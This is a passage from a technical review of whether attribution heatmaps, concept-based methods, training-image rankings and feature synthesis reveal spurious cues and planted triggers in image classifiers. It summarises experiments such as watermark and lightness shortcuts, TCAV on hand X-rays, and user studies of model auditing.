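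The score for known signals is the relevant one for such an engineer, even though she doesn't know the signal. She lacks a reason to pay attention to the tag. A user study can test whether people notice it without one, and Adebayo and colleagues also ran such a study.

The stricter condition is still realistic in some cases. A hospital that tests a purchased network on its own X-rays won't have another hospital's tag on any of them. A cue may also be so rare that a person who looks at 50 heatmaps never sees it. If it appears in 1% of images, the chance that 50 random images don't include it is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. We can learn little from the low cause-for-concern scores about how often engineers are in this position.

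Adebayo and colleagues also note that false-alarm scores are typically higher than cause-for-concern scores, and infer that the methods are more likely to make a sound model look defective than to reveal a defective one. This doesn't follow, because the false-alarm score compares heatmaps of images that both contain a tag, and a conspicuous object can make any two heatmaps more alike. Each score would need its own baseline before the two could be compared.

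### What the engineer has to know beforehand

Adebayo and colleagues recommend heatmaps only for confirming a suspicion that a classifier relies on a visible cue. The engineer must already have a particular cue in mind, inspect images that contain it, and compute the heatmap for the class tied to that cue.

The last requirement, choosing the heatmap for the right class, is easy to overlook. A five-class classifier produces five scores, each with its own heatmap. In the hand X-rays the tag is tied to pre-puberty, so the engineer should look at which pixels raise the pre-puberty score. The heatmap for the post-puberty score may not give the tag much weight. Someone who suspects a tag but doesn't know which class it favors would have to check all five heatmaps.

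Given the false-alarm results, the engineer should check whether the method also highlights the tag for a network that doesn't use it before she treats a highlighted tag as proof. She could train such a network on X-rays where the tag appears equally often in every class.

Someone who already has a suspected cue, suitable images and a target class can often test the network without a heatmap, by measuring its spurious score for that cue. A heatmap is more useful as a quick first look, or when the cue is hard to add or remove convincingly. The spurious score works just as well for blur, which the advice on heatmaps doesn't cover.

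## Do heatmaps follow what the model learned or what stands out in the image?

Adebayo and colleagues suspected that heatmaps mark a hospital tag even when the model doesn't use it, but their similarity score couldn't show whether they were right. A tag is bright and has sharp edges, so a method might highlight it for any network. That would undermine the usual view, stated in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), that an attribution method explains the model as it is, so a biased classifier's heatmaps will reflect its bias.

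Clark and colleagues tested this view in 2026 by changing what the networks learned while keeping the test images the same. They ran one experiment with a watermark and another with lightness, a whole-image cue.

### Three kinds of training

For the watermark experiment, the team used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to make three versions of the dataset. In the "tied" version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the "balanced" version, half of each class had it, so it didn't help tell the animals apart. In the "absent" version, no picture had it.

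The team then gave all the networks the same test photographs, once with the watermark and once without. Since every network saw the same pictures, any difference between their heatmaps must come from the networks. If the team had tested only the tied network, a heatmap that highlighted the watermark could have reflected either the network's reliance on the watermark or the watermark's visibility. The same problem applies to the horse tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found. Their classifier did use the tag, but a network that ignored it might have produced a similar heatmap.

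Clark and colleagues considered four reasons why a method might highlight the watermark, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Hypothesis | Reason for highlighting the watermark | Networks whose heatmaps should highlight it |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | It helps predict the class | Tied |
| Suppression | The network uses it to clean up other evidence | Tied and balanced |
| Novelty | The network has never seen it | Absent |
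| Salience | It is bright or has strong edges | All three |

They also allowed for a fifth possibility, some other property of the images that they had not controlled.

### Features that help without predicting the label

Suppression is the least obvious of these. A suppressor variable has no statistical link to the label, but a model can still use it to remove noise from a feature that does have one. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows how this works with two measurements, $x_1$, which is the signal plus a disturbance, and $x_2$, which is the disturbance alone. Suppose the signal is $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a cat, and the disturbance is the lighting.

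| Animal | Signal | Lighting | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Cat | −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dog | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Cat | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The lighting is the same for both animals, so $x_2$ alone can't distinguish them. No single cutoff on $x_1$ sorts all four pictures correctly, but the difference $x_1-x_2$ does. The gradient of this difference is $+1$ for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$, so a heatmap of absolute values gives both the same importance.

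The suppressor can even get more weight than the signal. Wilming and colleagues calculate the best classifier for a version with random noise in both measurements. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{w_2}{w_1}\right|=|c|\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in the first measurement, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times the signal's. Tests that delete or shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy also assign importance to the suppressor. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) return exactly these weights when the model is linear, so they also mark the suppressor as important.

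Whether highlighting $x_2$ is a problem depends on what the heatmap is for. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that only features statistically related to the label should count as important. But the classifier in the example relies on $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ from 2 to 4 in the first picture changes the result to $-1$ and the answer from dog to cat. Highlighting $x_2$ is therefore correct about the model, but it would mislead an engineer into thinking that lighting predicts the animal.

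The stricter definition also excludes some features that a classifier needs. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that features can be informative together when neither is informative alone. For example, if the label is whether two patches have the same color, the color of one patch doesn't help predict the label, but a classifier needs both colors.

One remedy is to measure how each feature varies with the model's output. In the four pictures, the covariance with the output is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the suppressor gets no importance. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend this idea to nonlinear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They fit a linear formula around one image, as LIME does, and then measure how the features of similar training images vary with that formula's output. They use the formula's output instead of the true label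 because covariance with the label would describe the task rather than the model.

They tested this on a benchmark from *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), built to study suppressors. A network has to recognize T-shaped and L-shaped figures in small gray images with noisy backgrounds. When the noise is smooth, neighboring pixels vary together, so the background next to a figure reveals the noise on top of it. The network can use those background pixels as suppressors.

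Most of the sixteen attribution methods in the benchmark did worse on smooth noise than on noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel. In two of the tasks, a plain edge filter that doesn't use the network at all beat nearly all of them. Networks with different designs but similar accuracy also gave very different heatmaps. Clark, Wilming and Haufe warn that the figures in one task stood out strongly, and their convolutional network's heatmaps scored well there. But every network whose heatmaps they scored had learned to recognize the figures, so the benchmark couldn't show whether a heatmap would highlight a visible object that the network doesn't use.

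### The watermark under all three conditions

In the 2026 watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and Deconvolution, a close relative of Guided Backpropagation. They also scored the edge filter's output and the raw image as if they were heatmaps.

Their score is the average importance of a watermark pixel divided by the average importance of a pixel anywhere in the image. Write $W$ for the set of watermark pixels, $D_W$ for their number, $D$ for the number of pixels in the image and $a_i$ for the importance of pixel $i$, averaged over the absolute values in the three color channels:

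$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{D_W}\sum_{i\in W}a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i}.$$

RIW stands for "relative importance on watermark", and a score of 1 means the watermark's share of the heatmap's weight matches its share of the image's area. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a score of 2 means about 24% of the heatmap's weight falls on it.

The scores for cat pictures with the watermark in a fixed position are as follows. Those for dogs are similar.

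| Cat pictures | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied network, watermark | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced network, watermark | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Absent network, watermark | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Tied network, no watermark | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

With most methods, the watermark got about twice the average importance whether or not it had predicted the class in training. The edge filter and the raw image, which don't use a network, scored 1.79 and 1.40. The watermark's importance was highest for networks trained without it, which is the opposite of what the informativeness hypothesis predicts.

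The last row is also evidence against informativeness. Because the watermark always appeared in the same place, an empty spot there was evidence for "cat", but the methods gave it barely more than average importance. The methods also mostly missed the evidence from absent marks in the bird experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

Clark and colleagues also looked for the pattern that accounts for the most variation across each method's heatmaps. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method and all three kinds of training.

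### How small is the effect of training?

Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the scores each factor explains. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explains between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε). The difference between tied and balanced training explains only 2% or 3%, although the tied network's scores are consistently higher. They conclude that the methods can barely distinguish a watermark that was informative from one that wasn't.

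The figures of 2% and 3% understate the effect of training because they pool pictures with and without the watermark. The large gap between those two groups adds to the total variation, which shrinks training's share of it. For the watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that whether training was tied or balanced explains roughly 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ.

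Even with LRP-αβ, the average scores of the tied and balanced networks differ by only about one standard deviation, so many heatmaps of a balanced network highlight the watermark more than many heatmaps of a tied one. An engineer who sees a highlighted watermark in a single heatmap therefore can't tell which kind of network she has.

### Reversing the number code

To find out what makes the watermark stand out to these methods, Clark and colleagues retrained the networks on the same pictures with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but a bright watermark now consisted of small numbers instead of large ones.

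GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients did the same for the tied and balanced networks but showed no visible difference for the absent networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was there, as the edge filter did.

One would expect this from Integrated Gradients, because it multiplies each pixel's gradients by the pixel's distance from a baseline of zeros. A pixel with brightness 0.9 gets a factor of 0.9 on the normal scale, where zero is black, and 0.1 on the reversed scale, where zero is white.

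"Salience" is a slightly misleading name for the result, because the watermark was equally visible to a person on both scales. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ may respond to visible edges, but the other three methods respond largely to how the software stores brightness.

### When the cue is the lightness of the whole image

For the second experiment, Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles from COCO, a large public image collection. They gave every photograph the same distribution of lightness, with an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then darkened some to an average of about 0.33 and lightened others to about 0.67.

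In the tied version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the neutral version, they left all the pictures at 0.5.

The performance measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen vehicle a higher vehicle score than a randomly chosen animal. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

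| Training data | Tied test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Neutral test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 96.8% | 64.3% | 87.0% |
| Balanced | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Neutral | 87.5% | 87.7% | 89.8% |

The tied network's drop from 96.8% to 64.3% shows that it relied heavily on lightness. A rule that used only lightness would score 87.5% on the tied pictures and 50% on the balanced ones. The network could still tell animals from vehicles when the lightness was neutral, so it had also learned cues other than lightness, but it often followed lightness when they disagreed.

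The networks received each picture as separate values for hue, lightness and saturation, and the score compares the importance of the lightness channel with that of the average channel:

$$\text{RIL}=\frac{\sum_i |a_i^{L}|}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_i\left(|a_i^{H}|+|a_i^{L}|+|a_i^{S}|\right)}.$$

RIL ("relative importance on lightness") is 1 if lightness gets a third of the total importance and 3 if it gets all of it.

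In the tied data, darkness predicted an animal as reliably as brightness predicted a vehicle. A correct explanation of the tied network should therefore give lightness more importance in both dark and bright pictures than in neutral ones. Explanations of the other two networks should not show this pattern.

Four of the five methods instead gave lightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, for all three networks. The raw pixel values follow the same pattern. The gap between dark and bright pictures was wider for the tied network, especially with LRP-αβ, but the distributions were otherwise similar. A network whose performance dropped sharply when the link between lightness and class was removed had nearly the same lightness scores as one that was unaffected by the link.

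Multiplying gradients by pixel values can produce a shift of this size without any learning. Suppose a pixel has a hue of 0.3 and a saturation of 0.4, and all three channels have equal gradients. Lightness then gets 32% of the importance when its value is 0.33, and 49% when its value is 0.67.

Deconvolution was the exception, because its scores for the tied network were slightly higher for dark and bright pictures than for neutral ones, as they should be, while its scores for the balanced and neutral networks didn't depend noticeably on lightness. This shows that an attribution method can reflect reliance on a whole-image cue. But the difference was small, and an engineer could find it only by splitting the importance into channels and comparing pictures of different lightness, which she would be unlikely to do unless she already suspected lightness. Deconvolution also didn't do as well with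 the watermark.

### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend mostly on low-level properties of the test image and little on the model. Their data strongly support the narrower claim that a highlighted watermark or lightness channel is poor evidence that the model relies on it. There are several reasons to doubt the broader conclusion.

The tied network clearly used the watermark, but it used the animals too, so even a perfect explanation method might show only a moderate increase. A rule that used only the watermark would reach an AUROC of 80% on the tied data, while networks trained without it reached about 90% on clean pictures from the animals alone. When the watermark's position varied, the tied network fell from 91.8% on tied pictures to 79.3% on balanced ones. The drop was much larger for lightness, so this objection is weaker there.

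The scores also discard the sign of each attribution. Suppose four watermark pixels have the values $+1, +1, +1, +1$ in one network and $+1, -1, +1, -1$ in another. Both networks get the same score, but the watermark adds 4 to the first one's output and nothing to the second's. Integrated Gradients values add up to the change in the model's output, so signed totals might have separated the tied network from the balanced one, but we can't tell from the published scores. The criticism still applies to the heatmaps people usually see, since many of them show absolute values.

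The watermark has some effect on both control networks. The balanced network may have learned to subtract it to detect the animal underneath, in which case a heatmap that highlighted the watermark would be right about the model. Clark and colleagues make this point and add that "correcting" such a network could make it worse, since it performed equally well with and without watermarks. The absent network was trained without watermarks, so it can't have learned to subtract them. But its AUROC fell from 89.7% on clean pictures to 85.0% on balanced ones, so some of the extra importance could correctly reflect the network's response to something new. Clark and colleagues accept that novelty and informativeness may both contribute.

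The team used one standard type of convolutional network and each method's default settings. They didn't test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or LIME. Their GradientSHAP used a baseline of zeros. The version that followed the watermark best in the bird study instead compared each photograph with others, many of which had the cue. This difference in baseline may explain why the two results differ, but neither study alone is enough to tell.

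### Other comparisons between networks

In some recent tests, heatmaps did change with training. In a small demonstration, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a 5-by-5-pixel white square to the top left corner of every automobile picture in the training set, then compares a second network trained without the square. For the second network, neither the gradient heatmap nor Grad-CAM often had its highest point in that corner. This is consistent with the watermark experiment, because a mark can get twice the average importance without containing the highest point.

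In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, SmoothGrad did well on brain scans where the target was the thickness of a brain region, which is much less conspicuous than a white logo. This suggests that a method doesn't always need an eye-catching target. Clark and colleagues tested five other methods, so their result may not extend to SmoothGrad.

The strongest counterevidence comes from Achara and colleagues, who compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from several networks on the same test images. In one task, networks recognized blond hair, and almost all the blond people in the training photographs were women. In another, networks detected fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and the diagnosis was linked to the patient's sex. The researchers weakened these links in steps by raising the share of training images that broke the pattern from 0.5% to 40%.

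At each link strength, the researchers measured how closely the suspect network's ranking of image regions correlated with that of a network trained to recognize sex, after subtracting what both shared with a network trained on balanced data. With the strongest link, the correlation was 0.96 for the photographs and about 0.91 for the X-rays with one type of network. As the link weakened, it fell below zero for the photographs and toward zero for the X-rays. The test images stayed the same, so their brightness and edges can't explain the change.

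The subtraction was essential for the X-rays because, without it, the similarity between the suspect network and the sex-recognition network hardly changed as the link weakened. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that most of a heatmap's content is common to networks that learned different things. The difference between heatmaps can be informative even when a single heatmap isn't.

The comparison originally combined about 1,000 test images into one ranking. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison for each image separately, then groups images with similar patterns. Its maps can be misread because a region can count as shared evidence whether both networks give it more importance than expected or both give it less.

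In the earlier study, the researchers tested whether their maps had found something the network used. They weakened the signal from the regions linked to sex, strengthened that from the regions linked to the task, and measured accuracy in the group where the network did worst. For the hair-color task, that accuracy rose from 21% to 75% with one type of network. When the maps' regions were shuffled, it stayed at 21% on average. For the chest X-rays, where the researchers think the cue is spread across much of the image, accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and with another type of network it fell from 35% to 33%.

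## Do concepts, training examples or synthesized images reveal more?

A heatmap only highlights pixels, so at best it shows where a blur or tint matters. Some other methods produce a concept, a training image or a synthesized image, any of which could identify the cue itself.

### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a finished network uses blur to recognize pre-puberty hands. She would proceed as follows:

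1. Collect blurred images as examples of the concept, and random images for comparison. In one case, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures of each concept.
2. Feed both sets to the network and record the activations in one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from these activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the blurred images.
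4. For each pre-puberty hand, calculate how fast the pre-puberty score changes when the activations move a tiny step along $v$.
5. Count the share of hands for which the score rises. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a vector. A meaningless vector should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it.

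The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative. Write $g(x)$ for the activations that image $x$ produces in the chosen layer, and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity to the concept is then

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k\big(g(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

In a toy layer with two units, the first measures average brightness and the second measures fine detail. Blurred examples have activations of (0.5, 0.1) and sharp ones (0.5, 0.9), so the vector for blur is $(0,-1)$. If the class score is 3 minus twice the detail, its gradient is $(0,-2)$ and the sensitivity to blur is 2 for every image, including sharp ones. The vector for brightness is $(1,0)$, so the sensitivity to brightness is 0. The engineer learns that blur matters and brightness doesn't, which she could not learn from the heatmaps of the toy detectors.

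The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which the concept raises the class score, regardless of how much. If the class score were 3 minus 0.002 times the detail, blur would hardly change it, but the TCAV score for blur would still be 1.

Kim and colleagues found that red was important to a standard network's recognition of fire engines, but they had no independent check on how much the network relied on red. Their linear classifiers could separate colors well in every layer, whereas concepts such as people and objects became easier to separate only in later layers. This suggests that information about a tint is available to TCAV.

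They did run such a check for a localized cue, captions written on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. Accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much each network relied on the picture. TCAV's results closely matched this for cabs and cucumbers. But when 50 people saw heatmaps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

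### When the concept vector points the wrong way

The classifier in step 3 learns the direction that best separates two sets of images. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that this may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. This is the same suppressor problem, occurring inside the network.

Suppose one unit measures blur plus lighting, and another measures lighting alone. If the lighting varies widely, the classifier must subtract the second unit from the first to isolate blur, so its vector points along $(1,-1)$. But blurring an image raises only the first unit.

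Now suppose the class score is the first unit plus twice the second. Blurring an image raises this score by 1. TCAV takes the dot product of the gradient $(1,2)$ and the vector $(1,-1)$ and gets $-1$, or about $-0.7$ once the vector has unit length. The engineer would wrongly conclude that blur lowers the score.

A corrected version, called Pattern-CAV, therefore avoids classifier weights. In the toy case, measuring how each unit changes with the blur would give the vector $(1,0)$ and the right answer.

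### The tag, the stripes and the blur

Adebayo and colleagues applied TCAV to their hand X-rays. As concepts, they tested the planted cues and six regions that a radiologist would inspect to judge bone age: three rows of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. They used 325 images for each concept, and a radiologist marked the regions. They trained each linear classifier 100 times and compared models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

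TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when it was tested for the cue itself. Scores for the six medical concepts, such as joints and bones, did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models, so testing only those concepts would not have revealed any of the cues.

The failure on blur is striking because the blur model must represent blur somewhere. Blurring the background usually switches its prediction to pre-puberty. Two possible explanations are that the concept vector points in the wrong direction and that no single direction in the tested layers captures blur. Adebayo and colleagues did not test either.

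Their account of the comparisons is also hard to follow. They define the known-signal measure as similarity to the correct explanation, so a significant difference should mean the method failed. Yet they treat the significant differences for the tag and the stripes as successes. Presumably they compared the spurious model with the normal one.

The same ambiguity affects their claim that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. They report no significant difference on the false-alarm measure. By their own definition, this would be a false alarm, because it would mean that a normal model's explanation looks like a spurious model's. However, they write that the normal models showed no reliance on the cues. The claim may be correct, but the published table doesn't establish it.

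### Can familiar concepts give a warning after all?

A newer method, described in *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026), suggests that ordinary concepts can give some warning of a shortcut. The user names a concept in words, such as "eyeglasses", and a model trained on images and text finds 50 pictures that show it. The method then covers the patches of each picture that best match the words and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. It needs no access to the classifier's internal activations.

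Their planted-shortcut test used only a localized cue, a block of solid color at a fixed position, with a different color for each class. They raised the share of training images that carried the block from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then averaged the importance of 26 genuine concepts for photographs of faces and 103 for everyday scenes, but did not score the block itself as a concept. This average should fall as a classifier relies more on the block.

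With Hide and Seek, the average importance did track the measure of reliance on genuine content, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. With TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was significant. This fits the X-ray study, where the medical concepts gave no warning. The TCAV result would be unsurprising if Tokas and colleagues used the standard TCAV score, because that score stays the same when a concept's effect shrinks equally on every image.

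A low average could prompt someone who doesn't know the shortcut to look for whatever the classifier uses instead. But someone with only one classifier has no obvious normal average to compare it with. Tokas and colleagues could see the decline because they had a series of classifiers trained on the same task.

They acknowledge that the method can't score a concept such as lighting, because no patch contains it. But for the concept "blurry", it ranked skateboard pictures with visible motion blur highest, while TCAV's top three pictures had no visible motion blur. That comparison used a handful of pictures and no planted blur. The indirect warning might still work for a color cast, since it requires hiding only the genuine concepts, but the test with the colored block doesn't show whether it would.

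### Letting software choose the concepts

ACE reduces TCAV's dependence on the user by generating the concepts automatically. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and gives each group to TCAV as a concept. A group of segments that all contain "MGH" would reveal the tag to someone who had not thought to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues found that ACE's segmentation separated their tag cue from its surroundings in 25% of the examples and was ineffective for their stripe and blur cues.

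The 25% figure for the tag may be enough for ACE, which needs enough similar segments to form a group, not one from every image. If 1,000 X-rays have the tag, 25% of them would supply 250 segments. The check covered only segmentation, so it doesn't show whether these segments would have formed a group that TCAV marked as important. ACE is less likely to reveal the blur, because even a segment that contained the whole background would look to most people like background.

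Pahde and colleagues group whole images by what the network used in them. Their study is one of the few to combine concept discovery with a planted whole-image cue. They brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart and none of the others, then trained three kinds of network. To check whether the networks relied on brightness, they brightened every test image.

| Network | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, brightened images | Normal hearts called enlarged, original images | Normal hearts called enlarged, brightened images |
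|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 83% | 52% | 7% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | 81% | 42% | 9% | 73% |
| Vision transformer | 80% | 25% | 12% | 97% |

The changes are large and in the expected direction. But no such figures are reported for networks trained without brightened images, so some of the errors could come from the brightening itself.

Pahde and colleagues start their search for the cue with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tag. They stop it at a hidden layer, where each channel responds to a particular pattern. For each X-ray, they record each channel's highest relevance anywhere in the image. They then plot the X-rays so that those with similar records lie close together, and a person inspects any group that stands apart.

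Taking the highest value discards the location, which makes the method suitable for brightness. Lapuschkin and colleagues had grouped ordinary heatmaps, which works only when a cue appears in about the same place each time. Grouping the hidden-layer records instead put the brightened X-rays in a clear group of their own for both VGG16 and the vision transformer.

The results depended heavily on what was grouped. When Pahde and colleagues grouped VGG16's channels instead of the images, no channel stood out for brightness, and they found the channels' example images hard to interpret. Another technique, PCX, summarizes each class by a few typical patterns of channel use. One of its patterns for enlarged hearts appeared to represent the brightened X-rays.

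An engineer could find such a group of X-rays without suspecting brightness. She would still have to work out what they have in common, though comparing their average brightness with that of the other X-rays would quickly show it. Pahde and colleagues knew which images they had altered and did not test whether someone without this knowledge would recognize the cue.

The method also depends on the cue being fairly uncommon within its class. When half of the heart recordings for one condition contained an added burst of static, those recordings looked like ordinary members of the class rather than outliers. In Adebayo and colleagues' hand X-rays, the method would have had no untagged pre-puberty images to contrast with the tagged ones.

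Pahde and colleagues also found color cues that nobody had planted, such as a bluish tint that activated a group of channels in a skin-cancer network. A dermatologist needs to judge such findings, because some color patterns are real signs of disease. For future work, Pahde and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders, which translate a layer's activations into a larger set of features, each meant to represent one concept.

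### Ranking the training images

Training-example ranking shows whole images, so a blur or a tint remains visible in the explanation. Influence functions estimate the effect of a training image $x_i$ on the error for a test image $x_t$:

$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for its error on an image and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The two gradients describe how the weights would have to change to reduce the error on each image. If these changes are similar, counting the training image more heavily during training reduces the error on the test image.

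The calculation takes a lot of computing power and can be inaccurate for deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained simple linear models to imitate the networks and ranked the training images for those models instead. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so the rankings describe the networks only approximately.

For test images with a known cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained that cue when the model relied on it. This held for the tag, the stripes and the blur, and training-image ranking was the only one of the study's three kinds of explanation that responded to blur in this way. But every pre-puberty training image had the cue, so a ranking that simply returned pre-puberty hands would also have returned images with the cue, even for a network that used the bones.

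Adebayo and colleagues also used the "identical class metric", a common measure of ranking quality. It is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class. A good model should connect a pre-puberty hand with other pre-puberty hands, so a high value seems reassuring.

The spurious models scored higher than the normal ones, an effect Adebayo and colleagues call "illusory confidence". In a hypothetical example, a normal model's ten top-ranked images for a pre-puberty hand might include seven pre-puberty hands and three from neighboring stages, for a score of 0.7. A model that relies on the tag might return ten tagged hands, which would all be pre-puberty because only that stage has the tag, so it would score a perfect 1.

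If the engineer pasted the tag onto an adult's hand, the top-ranked images should be tagged pre-puberty hands and the score would fall toward 0, which would probably expose the problem. But she would already have to suspect the tag to run that test. On images without the cue, the measure showed no significant difference between spurious and normal models.

### Drawing pictures of the trigger

Synthesis methods do not need a test image that contains the cue. They start from noise or an existing picture and adjust it until the network gives a chosen class a high score. If the network has learned to associate a smiley face with bullfrogs, a picture optimized for "bullfrog" might contain something like a smiley face.

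To test this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve triggers in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, as described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Each trigger makes the network choose an unrelated class. They altered or relabeled few training images, one in 3,000 for most triggers, and accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

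| Type of trigger | Examples | How often the trigger worked | Used to score heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face, green star | 92% to 98% | Yes |
| Style | Elephant skin, wood grain | 82% to 100% | No |
| Natural feature | Fork, donut | 31% to 43% | No |

A style trigger redraws the entire photograph with the textures and colors of another image. Like a tint or a blur, it has no single location, but it also adds a recognizable pattern. For the natural-feature triggers, Casper and colleagues changed only the labels of photographs that already contained the object.

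Casper and colleagues scored sixteen attribution methods by the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently beat a plain edge filter. They conclude that heatmaps struggle with debugging, but they tested heatmaps only on patches. Their score could not have covered the style triggers, because a style trigger affects the whole image. Its location map would have the same value everywhere, which makes the correlation undefined.

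They then tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new, on all twelve triggers. Each method produced ten pictures per trigger, and 100 people per method tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time overall, and none succeeded with the style triggers.

These methods may fail to reveal styles partly because several of the better ones produce a small patch to paste into a photograph, which suits a smiley face better than a change to the whole scene. This can't be the full explanation, because one method, TABOR, also failed when Casper and colleagues let it change the entire image to search for styles.

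The failure on styles is more notable because the task was easier than a real audit. The correct answer was always among the options, and the network responded to most of the style triggers almost every time. An engineer looking for an unknown color cast would have no list of candidates and could not be sure there was one to find.

A later competition used the same benchmark. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) write in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the entries set a new record, but that helping people diagnose such triggers reliably "remains challenging".

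## Can people find the planted cue with an explanation in hand?

Even when an explanation points to the right cue, its reader can draw the wrong conclusion. In the wolf-and-husky demonstration, explanations seemed to help students a lot, but later experiments with planted cues were less encouraging.

In one of the earliest tests, the caption experiment of Kim and colleagues, people who judged from heatmaps did barely better than guessing. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever SmoothGrad conveyed the right answer, Integrated Gradients did not, and vice versa. The participants never saw TCAV's scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better with them.

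### Would you recommend this model?

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers looked at photographs of dogs along with a model's predictions and heatmaps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

A model that relied on planted backgrounds got a median rating of 2 from people who saw gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps, and 3 from those who saw Integrated Gradients. The normal model got 4, 4 and 3, respectively. Most testers said the background-reliant model's heatmaps didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. They were harsher on a model trained with wrong labels, which got medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they based that judgment overwhelmingly on its predictions. Predictions are much less useful for detecting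 a shortcut, because the model is usually right when the cue is present.

Unlike the earlier study, the 2022 study included a group that saw no explanations and compared people who knew about possible shortcuts with people who didn't. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants and told a randomly chosen group of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, using SmoothGrad, TCAV, training examples ranked by influence functions, or the predictions alone.

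| Median rating | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant differences between the mean rating for each explanation and the mean for the group without explanations. The use of means is presumably why two groups can differ significantly even when both have a median of 4.

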